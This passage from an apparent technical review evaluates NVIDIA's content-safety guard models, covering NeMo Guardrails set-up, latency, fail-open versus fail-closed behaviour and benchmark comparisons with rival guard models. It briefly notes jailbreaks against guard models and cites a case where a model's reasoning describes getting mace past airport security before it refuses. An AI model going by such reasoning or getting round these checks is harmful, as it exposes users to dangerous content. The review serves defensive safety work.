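|---|---|---|
| General safety | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Financial advice | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Tax advice | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Prompt injection | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Game development | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Public prosecutor | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Book publisher | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Arabic language learning | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Film production | 0.86 | 0.73 |

The average is 0.85 in both modes. Reasoning helps a lot with the game developer's policy and hurts about as much with the film producer's, so operators should test both modes on their own policy. The explanations also vary in how useful they are to a human reviewer. In the cholesterol example, the model's explanation has more words about the output format than about the policy.

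### Connecting a guard model to an application

NVIDIA's open-source library for acting on a guard model's verdicts is NeMo Guardrails, which runs checks, called rails, around an application's main language model. NVIDIA's *Check Harmful Content with Nemotron Content Safety NIM* explains the set-up for Safety Guard v3:

1. In a configuration file, the developer declares two models: the main one, which answers users, and the guard model, under the name `content_safety`. The guard model can run on NVIDIA's servers or on the developer's own hardware.
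2. In the same file, the developer turns on an input rail, which checks the user's message, and an output rail, which checks the reply together with the message. Both rails refer to the guard model by its name.
3. A second file holds a prompt template for each rail, with slots for the message and, in the output template, the reply.
4. Each template names a parser, a small function that converts the guard model's text into a verdict. It also limits the length of the guard model's answer, in this case to 50 tokens.

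If either rail's verdict is "unsafe", the user receives "I'm sorry, I can't respond to that." NVIDIA's *Content Safety* describes an optional setting that detects the user's language and gives the refusal in any of nine languages. Developers can also change the wording. The rails can also return the violated categories, so an application could answer a message about self-harm with a helpline number instead of the standard refusal.

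In Meta's tiger example, the user asks about buying a tiger. The library puts the question into the input template, and the guard model should return "safe". The main model then writes a reply that suggests stealing a tiger from a zoo. The library puts both the question and the reply into the output template. The guard model should return "safe" for the question and "unsafe" for the reply, so the user sees the refusal message instead of the reply.

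If the user had asked how to steal a tiger, the input rail should have stopped the request, and the user would never have seen the main model's reply, even a good one. An operator who trusts the main model to refuse well could use only the output rail. The user would then see the model's own refusal, which is often more helpful than a fixed sentence. But the main model would have to process every harmful request, including jailbreaks.

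### Delay and streaming

With both rails on, an ordinary exchange needs two calls to the guard model, and NVIDIA has added several ways to reduce the delay. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration* describes a newer engine, IORails, that runs content, topic and jailbreak checks in parallel. If the configuration includes custom flows, the library falls back to the older engine and issues a warning. Version 0.22.0 also lets the main model start writing its reply while the input rails check the message. The library withholds the reply until the checks finish. This shortens the user's wait, but the operator also pays for replies that are discarded when a message fails the checks. The option works only when the application isn't streaming. Developers can also cache the guard model's answers, though caching is off by default.

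NVIDIA reports that running up to five guardrails in parallel adds about half a second of latency and improves policy compliance by a factor of 1.4 or 1.5 (it gives both figures). These figures are for the whole set of guardrails, so they don't show how much the content guard contributes.

The output rail is harder to use with streaming because the user sees the reply as the main model writes it, so the rail can't wait for the complete text. NVIDIA's *Configuration Reference* lists streaming for output rails as off by default, with a setting for the size of the chunks to check. Small chunks reach the user sooner but give the guard model less context. A sentence about mixing two chemicals might look harmless until the next chunk explains what the mixture is for.

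### What goes wrong in practice

NVIDIA warns that v3 may produce undesirable output if the developer doesn't follow its prompt template, and the instructions should stay the same in every language. Switching to another guard model requires a new template and usually a new parser. V2 and v3 return JSON, Reasoning 4B returns lines with "harmful" or "unharmful", and Nemotron 3.5 returns lines with "safe" or "unsafe". NVIDIA's own library needed a fix to parse Nemotron 3.5's answers, which the *Release Notes* list under version 0.24.1.

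NVIDIA estimated how often Nemotron 3.5 raises false alarms by running it on three sets of ordinary questions about images and assuming that every question was harmless. The model flagged 6% of questions about documents, 3% of those in a general knowledge test and 0.1% of those about diagrams. At a rate of 3%, an application that receives 10,000 harmless messages a day would block 300 of them. NVIDIA advises against relying on Reasoning 4B alone to make decisions. An operator could, for instance, automatically block only the most serious categories and have a person review the others.

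The guard models are weak on conversations with many turns. Ghosh and colleagues trained AegisGuard on Aegis samples that contained only a single message or a message and its reply. The templates in NVIDIA's instructions also include only the current message and reply. If a user describes a neighbour's shed in one message and asks "How would I open it?" in the next, the question looks harmless without the earlier message. A developer can add earlier turns to the template, but should then test the model on long conversations. v3 also accepts only about 8,000 tokens, including the instructions and categories. Longer documents need to be split or checked with a model like Nemotron 3.5, which accepts up to 128,000.

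The guard model's JSON answer can also be cut off, because the 50-token limit is enough for a short verdict but may not fit several long category names. Reasoning models need far more tokens because they write an explanation before the verdict. The default limit is 1,024 tokens, and NVIDIA's example for a reasoning model uses 2,048. NVIDIA says that if the explanation uses up the limit, the guard model returns nothing, which the parser typically treats as unsafe. The parser for Reasoning 4B also returns "harmful" when it can't read a verdict, according to NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.llm.output_parsers*.

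Failing closed means blocking whenever a check fails. This is safer, but a broken guard model can then stop the whole chatbot from working. Versions of the library before 0.24.0 did not always fail closed. As of 0.24.0, parsing errors no longer count as passed checks, and output rails block streamed text if a check fails. IORails now also distinguishes a policy violation from a technical failure, so an application can tell the user to try again later instead of implying that the question was improper. Developers on older versions can check whether theirs fails closed by switching off the guard model in a test environment and seeing whether messages still get through.

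## Testing the models against other guard models and choosing among them

### How to read the scores

An F1 score is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the test items are unsafe. The Aegis 1.0 test set has 639 unsafe items, 412 safe ones and 148 ambiguous ones. A model that flagged all 1,199 would have perfect recall, and its precision would equal the share of unsafe items. That share is 0.66 if the ambiguous items count as unsafe, which gives an F1 of 0.79, and 0.53 if they count as safe, which gives an F1 of 0.70.

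In 2024, Ghosh and colleagues reported an F1 of 0.85 for their defensive model and 0.76 for their permissive one. If they scored each model under its own treatment of the ambiguous items, both beat flagging every item by about 0.06. The original Llama Guard scored 0.62, which is worse than flagging every item under either treatment.

But Llama Guard ranked the texts by danger almost as well as the tuned models. Its AUPRC was 0.930, compared with 0.941 for both of them, while a random ranking would give 0.53 or 0.66. Its low F1 therefore comes mostly from flagging too few texts, and an operator could probably have made up much of the difference by lowering the threshold. Training did improve the ranking on ToxicChat, where AUPRC rose from 0.664 to about 0.70, but made almost no difference on OpenAI's moderation dataset.

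SimpleSafetyTests is a suite of 100 prompts about severe harms. The defensive model caught all 100, the permissive model 98, GPT-4 89 and Llama Guard 87. The defensive model evidently misses few blatant requests, but the test doesn't measure false alarms. Every prompt is harmful, so a model that flagged everything would also get a perfect score.

### AegisGuard against Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard

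For version 2.0, Ghosh and colleagues compared AegisGuard with other guard models on the four tests they had used to compare category lists.

| Guard model | OpenAI prompts | WildGuardTest prompts | WildGuardTest replies | XSTest replies | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.721 | 0.889 | 0.754 | 0.947 | 0.828 |
| AegisGuard with topic-following data | 0.810 | 0.816 | 0.775 | 0.862 | 0.816 |
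| AegisGuard | 0.770 | 0.821 | 0.757 | 0.883 | 0.808 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.788 | 0.768 | 0.700 | 0.904 | 0.790 |

AegisGuard's lead over Meta's Llama Guard 3 is smaller than the paper reports. The paper gives Llama Guard 3 an average score of 0.764, but the four scores it lists average 0.790. Using that average reduces AegisGuard's lead from 0.044 to 0.018. Llama Guard 3 also scores higher on two of the four tests.

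WildGuard has the best average, but in three of the four columns the test data resembles its training data. Only OpenAI's dataset is unlike the training data of all four models, and WildGuard comes last there. AegisGuard also has some connection to WildGuard's tests, since NVIDIA chose its jury based on how well it agreed with WildGuard. On balance, NVIDIA's claim that the two models perform about equally well seems fair.

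On the Aegis 2.0 test set, AegisGuard scored 0.868 for prompts and 0.866 for replies, against 0.819 and 0.835 for WildGuard. This time the comparison favored AegisGuard, which was trained on Aegis 2.0 data that includes some of the test prompts.

Ghosh and colleagues also report that AegisGuard identifies the right category with an accuracy of up to 94%, and 92% on OpenAI's dataset. They sorted the categories into broader groups and counted any answer from the right group as correct, because profane text, for example, may also be hateful or violent. An application that treats categories in the same group differently can't rely on these figures.

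### Other languages

Joshi and colleagues compared Safety Guard v3 with other models on eight tests in up to nine languages. Four of these tests come from the developers of the two leading models, two from NVIDIA's multilingual dataset and two from the PolyGuard benchmark. The last column below averages the other four tests. Scores from here on use a scale of 0 to 100.

| Guard model | Average F1, all eight tests | Average F1, four outside tests |
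|---|---|---|
| Safety Guard v3 | 84.17 | 87.65 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 83.10 | 85.15 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B (IBM) | 78.66 | 83.06 |
| V2 | 64.22 | 61.20 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 63.89 | 61.69 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 57.77 | 55.46 |

On its own benchmark, PolyGuard-Qwen beats Safety Guard v3 by 84.68 to 79.25 for prompts and 74.19 to 72.89 for replies. Safety Guard v3 leads on all four outside tests, but these consist largely of harmful or toxic prompts, so a model that flags a lot scores well on them. The results show that v3 misses less than PolyGuard-Qwen on these tests, but give little evidence of which model blocks more harmless messages.

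V2 scored surprisingly low on the prompts in NVIDIA's multilingual test set, at 63.92 compared with 77.56 for its untuned base model. English-only training seems to have lowered its score by about 14 points. On replies, the two models scored almost the same, at 78.96 and 78.54.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which introduces a rival guard model from Alibaba, reports that V2 scored 95.4 in English, 78.1 in Spanish and 21.1 in Arabic on toxic prompts from the RTP-LX benchmark, with an average of 42.7 over all languages. An operator with many users who write in other languages should therefore not choose V2 based on its English scores.

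Version 3 also seems to work in languages missing from its training data. Joshi and colleagues trained models on different numbers of languages and tested each on prompts in 17 languages. The model trained on English and Hindi averaged 79.13, the one trained on four languages averaged 84.30, and the one trained on nine averaged 84.95. Training on twelve raised the average by only another 0.39.

### Tests by outsiders

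Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested 18 guard models on prompts, replies and reasoning traces. A reasoning trace is the text a reasoning model writes before its reply, and it can be harmful even when the reply is not. In one of their examples, a model's reasoning describes ways to get mace past airport security, but the model then refuses to explain how to do it.

The benchmark has 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese. The unsafe prompts come from S-Eval, a collection of harmful requests and attacks, and the safe ones from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. Four models, two of them with their refusals suppressed, wrote the traces and replies. Three other language models then labelled everything by majority vote. People labelled only the items for which no model in the majority had quoted verifiable evidence.

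Judging by its training data, the model Wu and colleagues call NemotronGuard is Safety Guard v3. The table shows its results alongside those in *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), which introduces another competing guard model and gives averages over nine sets of text prompts and five sets of replies.

| Guard model | TRACE, prompts | TRACE, reasoning | TRACE, replies | GuardReasoner-Omni, prompts | GuardReasoner-Omni, replies |
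|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Guard v3 | 86.0 | 77.7 | 80.8 | 79.5 | 72.9 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 91.2 | 82.6 | 84.2 | 79.8 | 73.1 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B (Alibaba) | 88.3 | 84.3 | 86.1 | 80.9 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 88.4 | 75.7 | 83.6 | 84.2 loose, 76.8 strict | 76.3 loose, 78.8 strict |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B (OpenAI) | 87.0 | 79.6 | 81.4 | – | – |
| WildGuard | 86.4 | 59.6 | 69.9 | 77.1 | 74.7 |
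| Llama Guard 4 12B | 66.5 | 50.7 | 62.9 | 62.8 | 60.0 |

Safety Guard v3 scores a few points behind the best models and far ahead of Llama Guard 4. A model that flagged everything in TRACE would score about 73 on prompts, 63 on reasoning and 62 on replies. Llama Guard 4 scores lower than that on prompts and reasoning. Wu and colleagues found that v3 misses unsafe content considerably more often than it flags safe content.

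The TRACE scores for prompts may be somewhat too high for all the models. The safe and unsafe prompts come from different collections, so a guard model could tell many of them apart by style. Language models also produced most of the labels, which gives an advantage to a guard model that classifies harm in a similar way.

Size is a poor guide to quality in these results. The smallest Qwen3Guard has 0.6 billion parameters, less than a tenth as many as v3, but scored 85.5 on TRACE's prompts and 81.5 on its replies. It did worse on reasoning, at 71.8. For an application that only checks prompts and replies, it may offer similar protection and cost less to run. NVIDIA's own Reasoning 4B scored 80.0 on prompts and 71.1 on replies in *GuardReasoner-Omni*, close to v3 at half the size.

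TRACE is also a harder test of category labeling than NVIDIA's own. Version 3 reached an F1 of only 27 when assigning prompts to nine risk categories, compared with 62 for gpt-oss-safeguard and 53 for YuFeng-XGuard 8B. These categories differ from the Aegis ones, so the score partly reflects how well version 3 adapts to an unfamiliar list. The low score is still a reason to test the category labels before relying on them.

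Qwen3Guard has two scores in the table because its "controversial" label, which resembles Needs Caution, counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode. On prompts, the choice of mode changes the score by more than seven points, while v3 and PolyGuard-Qwen differ by less than one. The operator's decision about how to treat ambiguous texts can therefore matter more than the choice of model.

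Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives Qwen3Guard 8B an average of 90.0 on seven sets of English prompts, against 82.9 for V2. But that average uses whichever Qwen3Guard mode did better on each test, which an operator couldn't know in advance. With one mode throughout, Qwen3Guard averages about 86. V2 fell behind mostly on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, where its F1 of 75.2 means it missed about 40% of them. On the other six tests, it was level with Qwen3Guard in either mode. Qwen3Guard's lead on replies is more solid, at 83.6 in strict mode against 78.1 for V2.

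Of the Aegis models, *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes only the two from 2024. This benchmark is unrelated to the PolyGuard guard model. Kang and colleagues extracted more than 1,000 rules from the policies of companies, governments and professional bodies, and had language models write examples that break or follow them. The defensive Aegis model scored between 51.9 (on the EU AI Act) and 85.6 (on cybersecurity). It beat the permissive model in all twelve areas, by an average of 17 points.

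About half of the examples are unsafe, so a model that flagged everything would score around 67. The permissive model scored below that in eleven areas and the defensive model in three, including law, where it scored 52.1. A general list of hazards seems to be a weak substitute for the rules of a particular profession. IBM's Granite Guardian 3B did much better than the defensive model on both law, where it scored 80.2, and finance, where it scored 90.4 to the defensive model's 75.4.

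Guard models generally become less reliable when people try to get past them, and Ghosh and colleagues warned in 2024 that theirs might too.

### Nemotron 3.5

NVIDIA published scores for Nemotron 3.5 without any for rival models, but its *Nemotron 3 Content Safety Model* gives the predecessor's scores for comparison. F1 on XSTest's prompts rose from 77 to 85, and on WildGuard's test from 82 to 85 for prompts and from 74 to 77 for replies. On the Aegis 2.0 test, F1 fell from 87 to 86 for prompts and rose from 83 to 85 for replies. Most of the multilingual scores changed by no more than a point. They are also close to those of Safety Guard v3, which has twice as many parameters, so Nemotron 3.5 looks like the better starting point for a new application that needs NVIDIA's categories.

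The model's results on images are mixed. It scored 90 on VLGuard, but on MM-SafetyBench, a test of harmful requests with images, its accuracy was 55% and its F1 was 71. Those two figures are consistent with every item being harmful, in which case the model missed 45% of them. The update didn't improve on its predecessor's accuracy of 56%.

### Choosing a guard model during use

In their 2024 paper, Ghosh and colleagues proposed a way to choose among several guard models while an application is running. A program keeps a weight for each guard model and adjusts the weights as feedback arrives:

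1. Every guard model starts with a weight of 1.
2. When a message arrives, each guard model gives a verdict. The program picks one at random, with a probability proportional to its weight, and uses that verdict.
3. A person or another model supplies the correct label. Each guard model receives a loss *l*, for example 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct verdict.
4. The program updates each weight by the exponential-weights rule, w ← w·exp(−ηl), where η sets how strongly it reacts to a mistake.

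Suppose η is 0.05 and three guard models make 10, 25 and 40 mistakes in the first 100 messages. Their weights are then exp(−0.5) = 0.61, exp(−1.25) = 0.29 and exp(−2) = 0.14. Dividing each weight by the total gives selection probabilities of about 0.59, 0.28 and 0.13. With these probabilities, the program would make mistakes on about 18% of messages, compared with 10% for the best guard model. If the error rates stay the same, the best model's selection probability reaches 0.98 after 500 messages.

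The method comes with a guarantee about regret, the difference between the program's expected total loss and that of the best single guard model in hindsight:

R = E[Σ l(chosen guard model)] − min over guard models of Σ l(guard model)

Over T messages with K guard models, regret grows no faster than √(T log K). The standard bound is √(T ln K / 2), for losses between 0 and 1 and a suitable η. With three guard models, that means at most about 7 more mistakes than the best single model in 100 messages, and 74 more in 10,000. The average regret per message therefore shrinks towards zero, whatever order the messages come in.

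The guarantee doesn't mean that the best guard model is good. If all three miss a certain kind of scam, the program will too. The algorithm also keeps only one weight per guard model, whatever the message is about, so it can't learn to use one for drugs and another for hate speech, even though Ghosh and colleagues say that the method picks the most suitable guard model for the context.

Running every guard model on every message would be expensive, as would constant feedback, so Ghosh and colleagues suggest alternating between two phases. In the short phase, all the guard models run and the program receives feedback until its regret stabilises. In the much longer phase, only the best guard model runs, while people monitor it. The regret bound doesn't cover the long phase because it assumes feedback after every message. During that phase, the operator depends on the monitoring to notice changes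 in users' behaviour.

The researchers tested the algorithm on OpenAI's moderation data, one prompt at a time, with GPT-4 supplying the feedback. It performed nearly as well as the best guard model, but once it had settled on a model, it was slow to switch when another began to do better. A second version, which adds a small amount to every weight at each update, switched more easily. The test shows that the algorithm works, but only with GPT-4's judgement as the standard, and GPT-4 had caught fewer harmful prompts on SimpleSafetyTests than the tuned guard models it was now judging.

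Ghosh and colleagues argue that a guard model is still needed when there is a reliable source of correct labels, because in practice that source would be a compliance team, which can't check every message. They regard a language model as a poorer substitute for the team because it raises privacy problems, makes mistakes and may not follow a customer's policy.

The reply is partly convincing, because people can label a small sample and leave the rest to a guard model. But an operator could also use that sample to compare the candidates directly, by running each one on the same few hundred messages and keeping the one that makes the fewest serious mistakes. This is simpler, and it avoids exposing users to the verdicts of weaker guard models while the program learns. The online method is more useful if the best guard model keeps changing, for instance because attackers adapt to the one in use.

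NVIDIA released the defensive and permissive Llama Guard models individually. Its 2025 paper describes the earlier work as a dataset and models, and its instructions for Safety Guard v3 explain how to set up a single guard model. It is unclear whether anyone has used the ensemble in a real application.
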